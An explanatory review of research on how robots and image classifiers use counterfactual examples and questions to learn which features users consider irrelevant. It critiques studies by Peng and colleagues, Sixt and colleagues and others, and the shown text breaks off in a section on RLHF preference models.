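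Often more than one edit repairs the behaviour. For example, a robot might fail to make out a glass mug on a dark shelf, but succeed if either the mug is ceramic or the shelf is white. Peng and colleagues recognise that the answer may not be unique, and rely on the user to check the one they show. An owner who sees only the white shelf is never asked about the mug. Rodríguez and colleagues instead produce several edits at once and penalise any two that change the picture in similar ways. With the robot, this would give the owner one example with the ceramic mug and one with the white shelf, but the owner would have to answer a second question.

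### What the owner never sees

Peng and colleagues assume only that the list covers some of the features that affect behaviour. If the real cause is missing, the search may find nothing, which at least doesn't mislead the user, or it may find an edit that happens to compensate. In a dim room, for example, a white mug might be bright enough for the robot to see, and the owner would then answer a question about colour when the problem was the light. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that their features must also be ones that software can detect in an image and people can describe in words. Relative position is hard to capture this way, and presumably so is the way light falls on glass.

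Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that work together. Suppose the robot fails on a mug that is glass and has an unfamiliar shape, either of which would be enough to confuse it. Changing only the material or only the shape does not help, so a search that stops after single edits finds neither cause. Features can also duplicate each other. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Removing the headlights may not change the model's answer, because the other parts are sufficient. An edit that makes no difference is therefore weak evidence that the system ignores the feature.

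Most values of a feature never appear. The owner sees glass become ceramic, and has to imagine wood, tin and paper. Showing a few more values at random can still miss the ones the owner would object to. Suppose an owner would object to 8 of the 81 colours in the table-top environment. Three colours picked at random would include at least one of those eight only 27% of the time, and ten would miss them all about a third of the time. It would be better to show the values the owner is most likely to refuse, and a language model could suggest some, such as a paper cup in place of the mug.

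## How accurate users were in the robot study

In their main experiment, Peng and colleagues tested whether counterfactual examples help people in practice. Twenty people took part, in person, at MIT. They were 18 to 35 years old, 11 were men, and two had worked with machine learning. (Peng and colleagues also report that 24% had a technical background, which is impossible in a group of 20. Four or five people is the likely number.)

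Participants watched simulated agents fail at 12 tasks in three environments. These were the navigation game, the table-top environment, called VIMA, and Minigrid, in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and goes through it to a goal.

| Environment | What could look different | Tasks per person | Answers from 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation game | Colour of the goal | 3 | 60 |
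| Minigrid | Colour of the key, door or goal | 3 | 60 |
| Table-top (VIMA) | Shape or colour of the moved object or its target | 6 | 120 |

Each agent had learned its task in a standard arrangement, for example with a red goal in the bottom right-hand corner. The experimenters then made one of three kinds of change:

- An object looked different, such as a yellow goal in place of the red one.
- A new object appeared, either in the agent's way or off to the side.
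- Something outside the list of features changed, such as the goal's location.

Each user saw each kind of change once in each of the first two environments and twice in the third. For changed and new objects, the experimenters made the change irrelevant in half of the tasks and relevant in the rest. For instance, the colour of a yellow goal was irrelevant when the task was "go to any goal" but relevant when it was "go to the yellow goal".

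Before the test, participants learned what the features were and what a counterfactual demonstration is, and they saw an example of each kind of change. They were therefore better prepared than most new robot owners.

In the baseline condition, users watched the failed attempt, said which features (if any) had caused it, and then whether those features should matter for the instruction. In the counterfactual condition, they also saw an edited scene in which the agent succeeded, and answered the same questions. An answer about a changed object was correct if it included the right object and the right feature. For a new object, it had to include all the object's features, which in the table-top environment were shape and colour. If the cause was not on the list, the correct answer was "none".

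### Naming the changed feature

People who saw counterfactual examples named the changed feature more often than people who saw only the failure. The difference was significant in every environment (chi-squared test, p < .001) and largest in the table-top one, which has by far the most shapes and colours.

Peng and colleagues give the accuracies only in a chart, but the test result implies a large difference. If half of the 60 answers in the navigation game came from each condition, reaching p < .001 requires at least 10 more correct answers out of 30 in one condition than in the other, a gap of 33 percentage points. If all 20 people answered in both conditions, the gap was at least 17 points. The test treats every answer as if it came from a different person. One person's answers tend to be similar, so the true p-values are probably higher, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

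Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the two scenes differed only in the feature that participants had to name. When the cause was not on the list, there was no counterfactual scene to show. A participant could therefore have answered all 12 questions correctly without understanding anything about the agent, by naming whatever differed between the scenes and saying "none" when there was no second scene.

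Baseline participants had much less information. In Minigrid, they might see an agent get stuck in a room with a blue key, a green door and a red goal. Where it got stuck gave them at most a hint about which colour was new. To work that out, they would have to know the colours used in training, and Peng and colleagues do not say that participants saw these for each task.

The scoring rule was also lenient toward people who listed too many features. As Peng and colleagues describe it, extra features did not make an answer wrong, so someone who always listed every feature would be right on eight of the 12 tasks, and someone who always said "none" would be right on the other four. In the pilot, however, participants had to select the true set of relevant features.

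Peng and colleagues have a good reason for using such a revealing display, because people struggle to diagnose a black-box system from its behaviour alone, and the contrast between two attempts is meant to isolate the cause. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that people need to watch the second attempt. A sentence such as "the agent would have succeeded with a red key" might have worked just as well. In *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, a forerunner of this study, people also diagnosed failures better when they saw a mask showing which parts of the scene the agent was attending to.

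The display is also meant to let users notice when the search has found the wrong cause, but the experiment did not test this. The search used demonstrations from a simulated expert, and Peng and colleagues report no trials in which the example pointed to the wrong feature.

A working system needs the user to judge whether the feature should matter, but it has little need for the user to name the feature, because the computer already has a record of what it edited.

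### Judging whether the feature should matter

Peng and colleagues report one accuracy figure for this judgement. When the feature was relevant to the task, participants correctly rejected the proposed change 79% of the time and wrongly accepted it the other 21%. For example, if the instruction was to go to the blue object, the correct response was to reject changing the object's colour to red.

Each person had about four tasks of this kind, so the figure is probably based on about 80 judgements. Even if all 80 were independent, the margin of error would be roughly 69% to 86%.

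There is no matching figure for irrelevant features. This matters because a cautious participant who rejected 79% of all changes, whatever the instruction, would get the same score. Peng and colleagues compared answers on relevant tasks with answers on the corresponding irrelevant ones and found a significant difference (p < .001, Wilcoxon signed-rank test), which rules out that extreme case. They conclude that people do not "indiscriminately view all concepts similarly".

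That conclusion is justified, but it is consistent with a wide range of accuracy. With 80 pairs of answers, a test like this would typically give p < .001 even if participants had wrongly rejected half of the irrelevant features. Their overall accuracy would then be about 65%, and the robot would miss half the training it could safely have had. If they had accepted 95% of the irrelevant features, their overall accuracy would be 87%, and the robot would miss almost none of that training.

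Some of the 21% error rate may be due to the instructions more than the participants. When a new object blocked the agent's path, Peng and colleagues counted it as relevant, since the agent has to go round it. But their example of an instruction for such a task is "go to the goal, ignore the red distractor". Someone who took this literally and said that the distractor should not matter would have given a wrong answer. About half of the relevant tasks involved a new object, but Peng and colleagues do not report results for these separately. If all the errors came from tasks with new objects, participants were right about 58% of the time on those tasks and always right on tasks with changed objects.

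Errors in naming could also have affected the result. The experimenters asked whether the features a participant had just named should matter, so someone who named the door when the key had changed would have judged whether the door should matter. Peng and colleagues do not explain how they scored such answers.

More importantly, they do not compare this judgement between the two conditions. In their introduction, they write that counterfactual demonstrations significantly improved "the accuracy of user-identified TI concepts", where TI means task-irrelevant. But the test they report measured whether participants could name the changed feature, and it included tasks where the feature was relevant and tasks where the cause was not on the list. Counterfactuals may well improve relevance judgements too, for instance by making the alternative vivid, but participants might have done equally well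 if they had simply been told which feature had changed.

*A faster way to teach a robot*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, also treats the same two abilities as one. It describes the study as asking whether counterfactuals helped people identify elements that could change without affecting the task. In the article, Peng says, "Humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning." That fairly describes how well people named the feature, if spotting the difference between two scenes counts as reasoning, but it is harder to reconcile with their wrong answers to one in five questions about relevant features.

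### Who saw the counterfactuals

It is unclear whether the same people took part in both conditions. Peng and colleagues call the experiment "between-subject", meaning each person is in only one group, and they refer elsewhere to a baseline group and an experimental group. The total of 240 responses fits this design, since 20 people giving one response on each of 12 tasks would produce 240. But the description of the procedure suggests that everyone did both conditions, because the experimenters "first" show the failure and ask their questions, "next" show the counterfactual, and then repeat the process.

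The 79% figure is weak evidence for the second reading. If only 10 people saw counterfactuals, they would have judged about 40 relevant features, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 rounds to 79%. With 20 people and 80 judgements, 63 correct answers would give 79%. However, an uneven split of tasks could also explain the figure.

If the study used separate groups of 10, a few unusually careful people in one group could account for part of the gap. If everyone answered twice, the counterfactual always came second, when participants would have had more time and practice, and being asked the same question again could have suggested that their first answer was wrong. The chi-squared test would also be the wrong one in that case, because it assumes that the two sets of answers are independent.

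Peng and colleagues don't discuss these problems, but later experiments in the field show that they can be avoided. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, for example, the experimenters spread participants evenly over the six possible orders of the three conditions.

### Retraining with the answers

Peng and colleagues also tested whether better answers lead to better policies. They took only the tasks in which the changed feature was irrelevant, made altered copies of the demonstration, retrained the policy on them and measured its performance on 10 new tasks that fitted the instruction. They compared four ways of choosing which feature to vary:

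- random choice, with no human feedback
- feedback as accurate as that of the baseline participants
- feedback as accurate as that of the participants who saw counterfactuals
- perfect feedback, which always picked the right feature

Policies performed better when the feedback was more accurate, so those retrained with feedback as accurate as the counterfactual group's did better than those retrained with feedback as accurate as the baseline group's.

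However, the retraining did not use what each participant had actually said. For each environment, Peng and colleagues varied the correct feature as often as the group had answered correctly, and a random one the rest of the time. If p is the group's accuracy, the expected performance is therefore roughly

p × (performance with the correct feature) + (1 − p) × (performance with a random feature).

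Suppose that varying the correct feature gives 90% success and varying a random one gives 40%. A group with 50% accuracy would then reach 65% success, and a group with 80% accuracy would reach 80%. Because the counterfactual group was more accurate, its policies were bound to do better on average if varying the right feature helps at all. The experiment shows that it does, which is useful, but it adds no independent evidence about people.

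Because all these tasks had irrelevant features, no false acceptance could enter the training data. The 21% of wrong answers on relevant features did not affect the results, so the results do not show how such errors would affect a policy.

Peng and colleagues conclude that their method needs less effort from users, by which they mean fewer demonstrations. They do not report how long participants took to answer the questions or how demanding they found them.

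### An assigned goal or one's own

All the scores depend on goals that the experimenters assigned. Assigning goals let Peng and colleagues mark the answers and compare different "user-desired rewards". Other researchers in the field do the same. In *CRED* (2026), a study of how robots can learn from people's choices between routes, the researchers told participants to prefer routes that avoided electronics on a table or asphalt roads on a map, so that there would be a correct answer.

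The disadvantage of assigning a goal is that its wording can reveal the answer. "Go to the yellow goal" contains a colour word, and "go to any goal" contains "any". A participant or a computer could judge every changed object correctly by checking whether the instruction mentioned the feature. Hwang and colleagues use GPT-4o in a similar way, giving it a command and a description of the scene and asking which parts of the description matter.

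In this experiment, the relevant preferences came from the task definition, so the 79% figure shows that participants could usually apply an instruction to a new scene, which is a skill a robot's owner needs. Peng and colleagues interpret the figure as confirming that people have preferences which the task definition may leave out, but participants did not reveal anything that the instruction had left out. In the mug example, the robot needs its owner to supply such a preference because "get my mug" does not mention glass.

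It is hard to predict whether people would do better with goals of their own. They wouldn't have to remember or interpret someone else's instruction, and they would have no reason to treat their own preference as a test question. Assigned goals can also cause errors unrelated to judgement. In the study of routes, a few results were far out of line with the rest, and *CRED* suggests this may be because some participants didn't follow the instructions.

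An owner's goal, however, may be vague. Someone who says "my mug" may never have decided whether the glass object counts, and might change their mind once the robot brings the wrong thing. The MIT participants had one clear goal at a time, so someone told to find the yellow object could not be partly satisfied with an orange one.

An experiment could test this without assigning goals. Participants could say whether the material of their own mug matters, and later choose between several objects the robot might bring. If someone called material irrelevant and then sent back the glass one, the experimenters would know the first answer was unreliable, or at least that it did not cover glass. This would test the answer against something the person cares about, though it would not reveal their "true" goal. The experiment would also benefit from including older people, because the MIT EECS article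 mentions helping the elderly with daily tasks as a long-term aim, and nobody in the robot study was over 35.

### Later work

There appears to be no published replication of the experiment, and no version with a physical robot. MIT EECS reported when the study was published that the researchers hoped to try the method on real robots. *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023), a master's thesis from a few months earlier, presents the same framework and the same kind of result, so it is not an independent test.

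Most related work since then has not addressed whether users judge relevance correctly. Some methods let designers decide what is relevant. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, started with two simulated policies that succeeded in 96% and 90% of ordinary trials. Under 22 visual changes, including different lighting, extra objects and a cloth under the objects being handled, average success fell to 30% and 32%. They then compared the policy's actions in matched pairs of images, with and without a change, to find which changes affected its actions most. Retraining on 20 to 30 examples chosen this way worked much better than using the same number of random ones.

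All of this assumes that the changes are irrelevant, which the designers decided in advance. D'urso and colleagues recognise that such assumptions are risky, because a shadow or a surface texture may be useless in one situation but show how an object is positioned in another.

Other methods use the user's answer without checking it. In *CIVIL* (2025), a person attaches markers to the important objects and names them while demonstrating a task. During training, the software blacks out the parts of the image that contain none of these objects. The researchers explicitly assume that the teacher understands the task, so the robot can rely on the teacher to identify what matters. If the teacher forgets an object, the robot learns to ignore it. Three people in the pilot listed too few features, which suggests that this could happen quite often.

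Peng has also worked on methods that need less from the user. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues describe a system that adds missing features "without any human input". They tested it in simulation and on real robots.

The closest thing to a follow-up on a physical robot is *Robots That Know What to Ask*, co-written by Andreea Bobu, one of Peng's co-authors in 2023. But its participants never had to say whether a feature mattered. As in the earlier experiment, the system's explanation always named the right feature, so that the researchers could study the form of the message separately from the accuracy of the diagnosis.

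Participants disagreed about which form was best. Five preferred to hear the feature's name, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, and two wanted neither. Workload ratings were similar in all three conditions. People who liked watching said it gave them a specific movement to correct, while people who liked the explanation said it told them where to direct their effort. A counterfactual example, which the study did not include, could offer both because it shows an attempt and singles out a feature.

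## How people misread counterfactual images

In the robot study, a simulator drew the edited scenes, so each one differed from the original only in the chosen feature. Images from a generative neural network isolate a feature less cleanly. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people interpret such images. In the main experiment, 240 people each saw one of three displays about an image classifier. They then judged whether each of five visual features was relevant "for the system" and wrote a short justification.

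This question is about what the classifier uses, whereas a robot's owner has to say what the robot should use. By definition, the two kinds of animal differ only in their legs, so someone thinking about what should matter would call the legs relevant and the other four features irrelevant. Sixt and colleagues would have marked two of those five answers wrong, because the classifier also relied on colour and shape. Their accuracy figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often owners judge irrelevance correctly. But an owner looking at a counterfactual example must first work out which feature made the difference before deciding whether it should matter, and the study tests something close to that step.

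### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt and colleagues invented the animals so that nobody would know anything about them beforehand. Each has a spine of four blocks and legs made of four more. One pair of legs always sticks out, while the other slides inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". The software can also separately vary the animal's colour, block shape and posture, and the background colour.

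The two animals look the same in a narrow range of leg positions, where other clues can help a classifier tell them apart. Colour helps because a Stretchy is more likely to be red and a Peeky blue in these ambiguous cases. Block shape is also correlated with the type of animal, but only when the legs already make the type clear. Background and posture are unrelated to the type.

A classifier may not use every clue in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues changed one feature at a time to measure what theirs had learned. In the table, R² is the share of the change in the classifier's score that a linear relationship with the feature explains.

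| Feature | Predictions that flipped | R² | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 | Relevant |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.000 | Irrelevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 | Irrelevant |

Bending the animal flipped almost as many predictions as changing the shape of its blocks. Sixt and colleagues still count posture as irrelevant because it didn't shift the score in a consistent direction. That makes sense for someone looking for biases, but an engineer who wants invariance would also want to remove the random flips. The participants who called posture relevant, about 30% of those who saw the plain images, therefore had a reasonable case.

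### Three ways to show the same classifier

Each display had ten rows of five images. The plain grid contained ordinary pictures, sorted into columns from "very certain for Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain for Stretchy". In the counterfactual display, each row showed one animal redrawn five times to move the classifier's score from one end of the scale to the other. The third display showed "concepts", groups of images in which the software had highlighted regions that produced similar activity inside the network.

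The counterfactual images came from the classifier itself. It turns an image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and calculates the score wᵀz + b, where w holds the weight of each number. Because the network can also run backwards, a counterfactual image is

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw),

and its score is higher than the original's by αwᵀw. The formula does not refer to legs, colour or any other feature that a person could name. Everything the network associates with a higher score changes at once, whereas the search by Peng and colleagues edits entries in a list and keeps a record of them.

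The participants were better prepared than most users would be. They had academic degrees, watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Sixt and colleagues then removed 48 of the 240 because their written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. Those removed included 18 of the 80 people who had seen counterfactuals and nine of the 80 who had seen the plain grid. The counterfactual scores therefore come from a more heavily screened group and may be slightly inflated.

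| Feature | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Plain grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| **All features** | **84.5%** | **80.8%** | **32.2%** |

Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would outperform the plain grid, but the overall difference was not significant (P = 0.441). One display could still be better than the other. If each person's five answers were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for the grid to a nine-point advantage for counterfactuals.

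The overall figures also hide a trade-off. Counterfactuals helped people notice leg position and colour but misled some of them about the background. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, though Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons. The counterfactual group averaged 90.9% on the three relevant features, compared with 79.4% for the grid group, but 75.0% on the two irrelevant features, compared with 83.1%. At these rates, the grid would give higher overall accuracy if fewer than about 41% of the features were relevant. That seems likely in a real kitchen, where most of what the camera records has nothing to do with the mug.

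People using the concept display scored worse than chance on every feature (the paper's text gives the overall score as 31.7% instead of 32.2%). They were not just guessing, since 81% called the background relevant and 68% called the animal's colour irrelevant. Highlighting shows where an important feature is, but it can't distinguish between an animal's colour, shape and legs because they are all in the same place. One participant expected only the legs and the end of the spine to be highlighted if leg position mattered, but found the whole animal highlighted in every image.

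### A background that changed by accident

Thirteen of the 62 people in the counterfactual group wrongly called the background relevant. According to the written answers, 21 people noticed that the background colour changed slightly along the rows. Twelve of them took this as a sign that the classifier used the background, and the other nine decided the change was too small to matter. Another 29 saw no change and correctly called the background irrelevant, so people who noticed the change were more likely to be wrong.

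The change participants saw in the background was real. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the value of each feature from an image, and used it to measure how much the features varied along a row. On scales that run from about 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.662 on average, the animal's colour by 0.440 and the background by 0.045. It was also reasonable to infer that the background mattered, because such a row is meant to show what matters by changing it. Participants could not tell from the images that the large change in the animal's colour was meaningful and the small one in the background was not.

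Suppose an image editor changes a mug from glass to ceramic and also makes the shelf a little lighter, and the robot then succeeds. The owner might blame the earlier failure on the dim shelf and correctly say that lighting should not matter. If the engineer takes this as permission to vary the mug's material, the owner has approved a change they never considered.

A system that edits one named feature can reduce this risk by labeling what it changed. In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) built explanations of this kind for image classifiers. One example is that adding stripes to a picture of a dog would make the classifier call it a thylacine. They report that these explanations improved people's understanding of the classifier more than heat maps or pixel-level counterfactuals did. With a label, the owner would know which feature to judge, but not whether the lighter shelf had contributed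 to the robot's success.

### Expecting every image to agree

Colour was the hardest relevant feature to find with the plain grid. In an earlier experiment, only 49% of the 43 usable participants had found it that way. Many people in both experiments seem to have expected a relevant feature to separate the two animals perfectly. One participant in the main experiment dismissed colour because "there are blue stretchy and also blue peeky animals". But the classifier used colour as one clue among several, not as a strict rule, so exceptions were inevitable.

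Most people who reasoned in this all-or-nothing way missed the colour bias, whichever display they saw. Others thought in terms of tendencies. One participant in the counterfactual group wrote that Peeky was "more likely to be blue", acknowledged exceptions, and concluded that colour might help the system to decide. The counterfactual rows probably made the tendency easier to see, because each row shows a single animal whose colour shifts in a consistent direction.

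Another weakness of the plain grid of ordinary images is that it shows which features accompany the classifier's predictions, and these aren't necessarily the ones that influence it most. People found block shape far more often than colour (93.0% against 59.2%), although changing the colour flipped nearly twice as many predictions. Shape was more visibly correlated with the type of animal in the pictures.

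Editing one feature cleanly would not by itself correct all-or-nothing reasoning. Changing the animal's colour flipped 7.1% of predictions, so ten random pairs of images that differed only in colour would have about a 52% chance of including at least one flip. Ten pairs that differed only in background would have a 23% chance. Someone who looked only for flips could conclude that the background mattered and colour did not. The classifier's score is more informative because it can shift consistently in one direction without crossing the threshold.

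A robot also either succeeds or fails on any one attempt. If a policy drops glass mugs three times in ten, an owner who sees it carry one safely may rule out material as the cause. The owner's goal is usually less statistical, since "my mug" either includes the glass one or doesn't. But an owner who would accept some materials and refuse others could make a similar mistake by seeing one acceptable example and deciding that material never matters.

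### Other tests with people

Tests of other visual explanations also give reasons for caution. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed nearly 1,000 people heat maps or matching image patches as explanations of a classifier's predictions. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they used the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), heat maps were enough for people to identify biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

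Counterfactual images have worked better as teaching material. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) trained people to tell apart similar categories, such as Monarch and Viceroy butterflies. Some people studied counterfactual images, which change a picture from one category to the other but keep the rest of it the same. They did significantly better than people who studied unpaired images.

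This doesn't contradict the result of Sixt and colleagues, because the tasks are different. A Viceroy has a line across its wing, a smaller head and different dots, and a learner benefits from seeing all of these change together and never has to say which one matters. For a robot's owner, several simultaneous changes would make the question ambiguous. The teaching result suggests that people are good at using paired images to notice subtle differences, which is why an unintended difference can mislead them.

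*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) examines a judgement closer to the one an owner makes. Six computer science graduate students marked features that a classifier had learned but should not use, such as the background in pictures of birds. When the features were shown as image patches, pairs of students agreed on 97.9% of them in one dataset and 82.4% in another. Agreement fell to 51.4% and 44.8% when the features were shown as words.

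The instructions for patches and words differed, so the results don't establish that pictures make relevance easier to judge. For patches, students had to mark anything that did not focus on the correct object, which they could often decide at a glance. For words, they had to decide what seemed "irrelevant or non-causal", which leaves much more room for interpretation. Agreement between two students also doesn't guarantee that either is right.

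### Making the display harder to misread

An obvious remedy for the background error is to change only one feature. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a clear change to one feature is easier to understand than a faint combination of unrelated changes, even if the combination alters the image less. In one experiment, they used counterfactuals to correct a classifier that judged a square's brightness by its background. The full method removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors, but only 68.7% without the part that limits how much of the image changes. However, the experiment replaced the user with a computer program that had access to the right answers. Such a program cannot misread an image, so the experiment may underestimate how much a person would benefit from seeing only one feature change.

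Designers need to check that an edit changes only the intended feature. One way, described in *Causal-Adapter* (2025), is to run the image generator without requesting an edit and measure how far the result differs from the original. This would catch a generator that always lightens the shelf, but it would have missed the problem that Sixt and colleagues found, because their network can reproduce an unedited image exactly and the background drifted only when the score changed. To catch that problem, a designer has to measure the other features after each edit, as Sixt and colleagues did with their second network.

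Another option is to ask people to rate the edits. In a user study for *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), participants compared original and edited pictures of faces and birds and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each edit changed only the intended feature. But if half the raters miss a change in the background, as many participants in the animal study did, the edit may get a good average rating and still mislead the half who saw it.

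People who reason in all-or-nothing terms need to see several examples of the same edit. To see that glass only sometimes causes trouble, the owner needs to watch the robot handle glass and ceramic mugs in several scenes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends a different kind of variety, in which each counterfactual ideally changes a single feature and the whole set reveals every feature that matters.

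People can take in only a limited number of examples. In *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 330 people estimated house prices or salaries from similar cases. Their estimates improved when they saw two cases instead of one, but got worse when a fourth was added to three. The most successful display moved from each known case to the new one in small steps, ideally changing one attribute at a time. It also followed the AI model's predictions more closely than the alternatives did, so the single-attribute steps may not fully explain its success. The study used tables of numbers rather than images, but the limit on attention probably applies to both. A robot could show two or three pairs of attempts and summarise the rest as counts, such as 14 successes out of 20 with glass and 19 out of 20 with ceramic.

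The display should also include the plain grid. Only three of the 71 people who saw it called the background relevant, presumably because background colours varied freely in every column. Similarly, seeing a few ordinary attempts, both successful and failed, could help an owner dismiss an accidental change in the shelf. Nobody in the animal study saw both displays, so it is unknown whether people would combine the evidence well or just have more to look at.

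Alternatively, owners could test their suspicions themselves. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) presents a mock-up in which the user selects a different attribute for a bird and sees the image and the classifier's prediction update. With a control like this, someone who suspected that the background affected the prediction could change only the background and see whether the prediction changed.

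To find out whether counterfactuals are worth the effort, researchers also need to compare them with ordinary examples. In the robot study, the baseline participants saw only a failed attempt. In contrast, Sixt and colleagues gave every group 50 images and detected no overall advantage for counterfactuals. A fairer test with robots would show the baseline group an ordinary success alongside the failure.

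## How question wording and effort change the answers

A robot can ask its user which features matter to a task or which ones it can ignore. In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018) found that one of these questions produced more useful lists than the other, even though they sound like two ways of getting the same list.

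### Picking features or ruling them out

Thirty people on the Georgia Tech campus helped a robot learn to sort groceries into produce, snacks, tins and jars, and drinks. The robot had 84 low-level features, which participants could tick individually or by category. Ten people picked the features that would best tell the four classes apart. Another ten marked the features the robot should ignore. The last ten chose three example objects from each class, and software worked out the useful features from those.

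The researchers trained classifiers with each person's choices and tested them on 1,000 images. Picking features led to fewer errors than marking features to ignore, both with 12 training images (p < .01) and with 100 (p < .05). With 12 images, picking features also beat both choosing examples and an automatic selection method (p < .001 in each case). With 100 images, these three methods did not differ significantly. Bullard and colleagues had expected people to do best by choosing examples, because some of a robot's features are hard to interpret.

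The p-values overstate the evidence because the 100 results came from ten people. Each person's list of features was used with ten random training sets, and results from the same list tend to be similar.

Bullard and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future work. One likely reason is that an overlooked feature stays out when people pick features, but stays in when they rule features out. Only 14 of the 84 features describe an object's own colour, size, shape, texture or weight. The other 70 cover where things are, how they are turned, what the robot's arms are doing and how noisy the room is. A person who picks features therefore has few to select, while a person who rules them out has to get through most of the list.

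For data augmentation, the safer default is to treat a feature as relevant unless the user says otherwise. If the robot treats every unpicked feature as irrelevant, augmentation will vary those features in the training copies, and three of the five people in the pilot by Peng and colleagues left out a feature that mattered. In the grocery task, such an omission might do little harm, because an object's volume carries much the same information as its length and width. Asking users to pick the relevant features is probably the better way to build a small classifier, but asking them to mark what the robot can ignore may be a safer way to decide which features to vary.

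The experiment can't settle this because it measured how well the classifiers worked, not whether each choice was correct. Participants were also asked what helps to predict an object's class, rather than what should influence the robot. The groceries stood on the table in groups, one for each class, so location was an excellent clue in that room, but few people would want a robot to recognise a tin of soup by where it stands.

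In an online follow-up, 48 students saw a picture of each of three tasks and ticked the features they thought most useful. Bullard and colleagues kept the features that at least half the students had ticked and compared them with lists that earlier researchers had tested. The students' lists were close to the researchers' for playing Pac-Man and for steering a robot through a crowd, but not for telling fire, smoke and heat reflections apart in thermal images, where the useful features were statistics such as the skewness of pixel intensities.

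The students may also have done worse on the firefighting task because they were less familiar with firefighting than with Pac-Man. A majority vote can also produce a good list even if most individual lists have gaps. Still, it seems sensible to ask the mug's owner about "material" rather than "surface reflectance", even if reflectance is the actual problem for the robot's camera.

### Pouring at different heights

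A question can be ambiguous even when everyone understands the feature it asks about. When Cakmak and Thomaz had a robot question 18 people about pouring soda, it asked "Can I pour at different heights?" while moving its arm to several heights. A "yes" could mean that only the heights shown were fine, that some others were too, or that any height would do. A robot that took the answer to mean any height might pour from far above the cup. One participant wrote that they could not answer yes or no because "it depended".

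The same people also judged complete attempts at pouring cereal and gave extra demonstrations of adding salt. The table shows the average times and how many of the 18 people ranked each kind of request easiest or hardest to answer.

| What the robot requested | Time to ask | Time to answer | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on a complete attempt | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 10 | 4 |
| A new demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 3 | 7 |
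| An answer about a feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 5 | 7 |

Some participants, all non-native English speakers, misunderstood a feature question, and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without these cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds, only slightly longer than a verdict on a complete attempt. Thirteen people thought the feature questions were the smartest, but Cakmak and Thomaz did not check whether the answers were right. They also used a different pouring task for each kind of request, so the rankings may partly reflect the task.

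People who ask about features often show what they mean. In the experiment with human learners, 59% of feature questions came with a gesture or an action, such as trying several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do something similar with a counterfactual example. If it asks about "different materials" while the owner is looking at a glass mug and a ceramic one, the owner at least knows two of the materials the question covers.

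### What comes with the question

A robot can also say more about the situation before it asks. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) investigates how such additions improve people's answers. A related paper, *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010), identifies the five most common additions in earlier systems: the system's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of context, a predicted answer and a request for feedback. It reports two studies of which combination produces the most accurate answers.

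Most of these additions would suit the mug example. The robot could say that it was fetching the mug when it hit the table, that it succeeded in the edited scene, and that only the mug's material had changed. Including a predicted answer is more doubtful. A good prediction can help a hesitant person classify data, because there is a right answer to find. But the robot is asking to find out what the owner wants, and if the owner just goes along with its guess, the answer is only as accurate as the guess.

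People can be influenced by information that nobody has told them to use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's choices between examples of behaviour.) In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. After learning these rules, participants saw pairs of short paths and chose between the two paths in each pair.

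There are at least two reasonable ways to choose. One is to add up the points collected along each path, Σ rₜ. The other is to judge the decisions, by adding up how much each move gave away compared with the best one available:

regret = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Q is the expected total reward, as before, and V(s) is the highest Q available in situation s. Suppose one path goes three steps straight towards the destination and scores −3, while another goes three steps away from it, picks up two coins and scores −1. The second path scores higher, but it leaves the vehicle six steps farther from its destination than the first does, and the two coins do not make up for that. The second path has a regret of 4 and the first a regret of 0.

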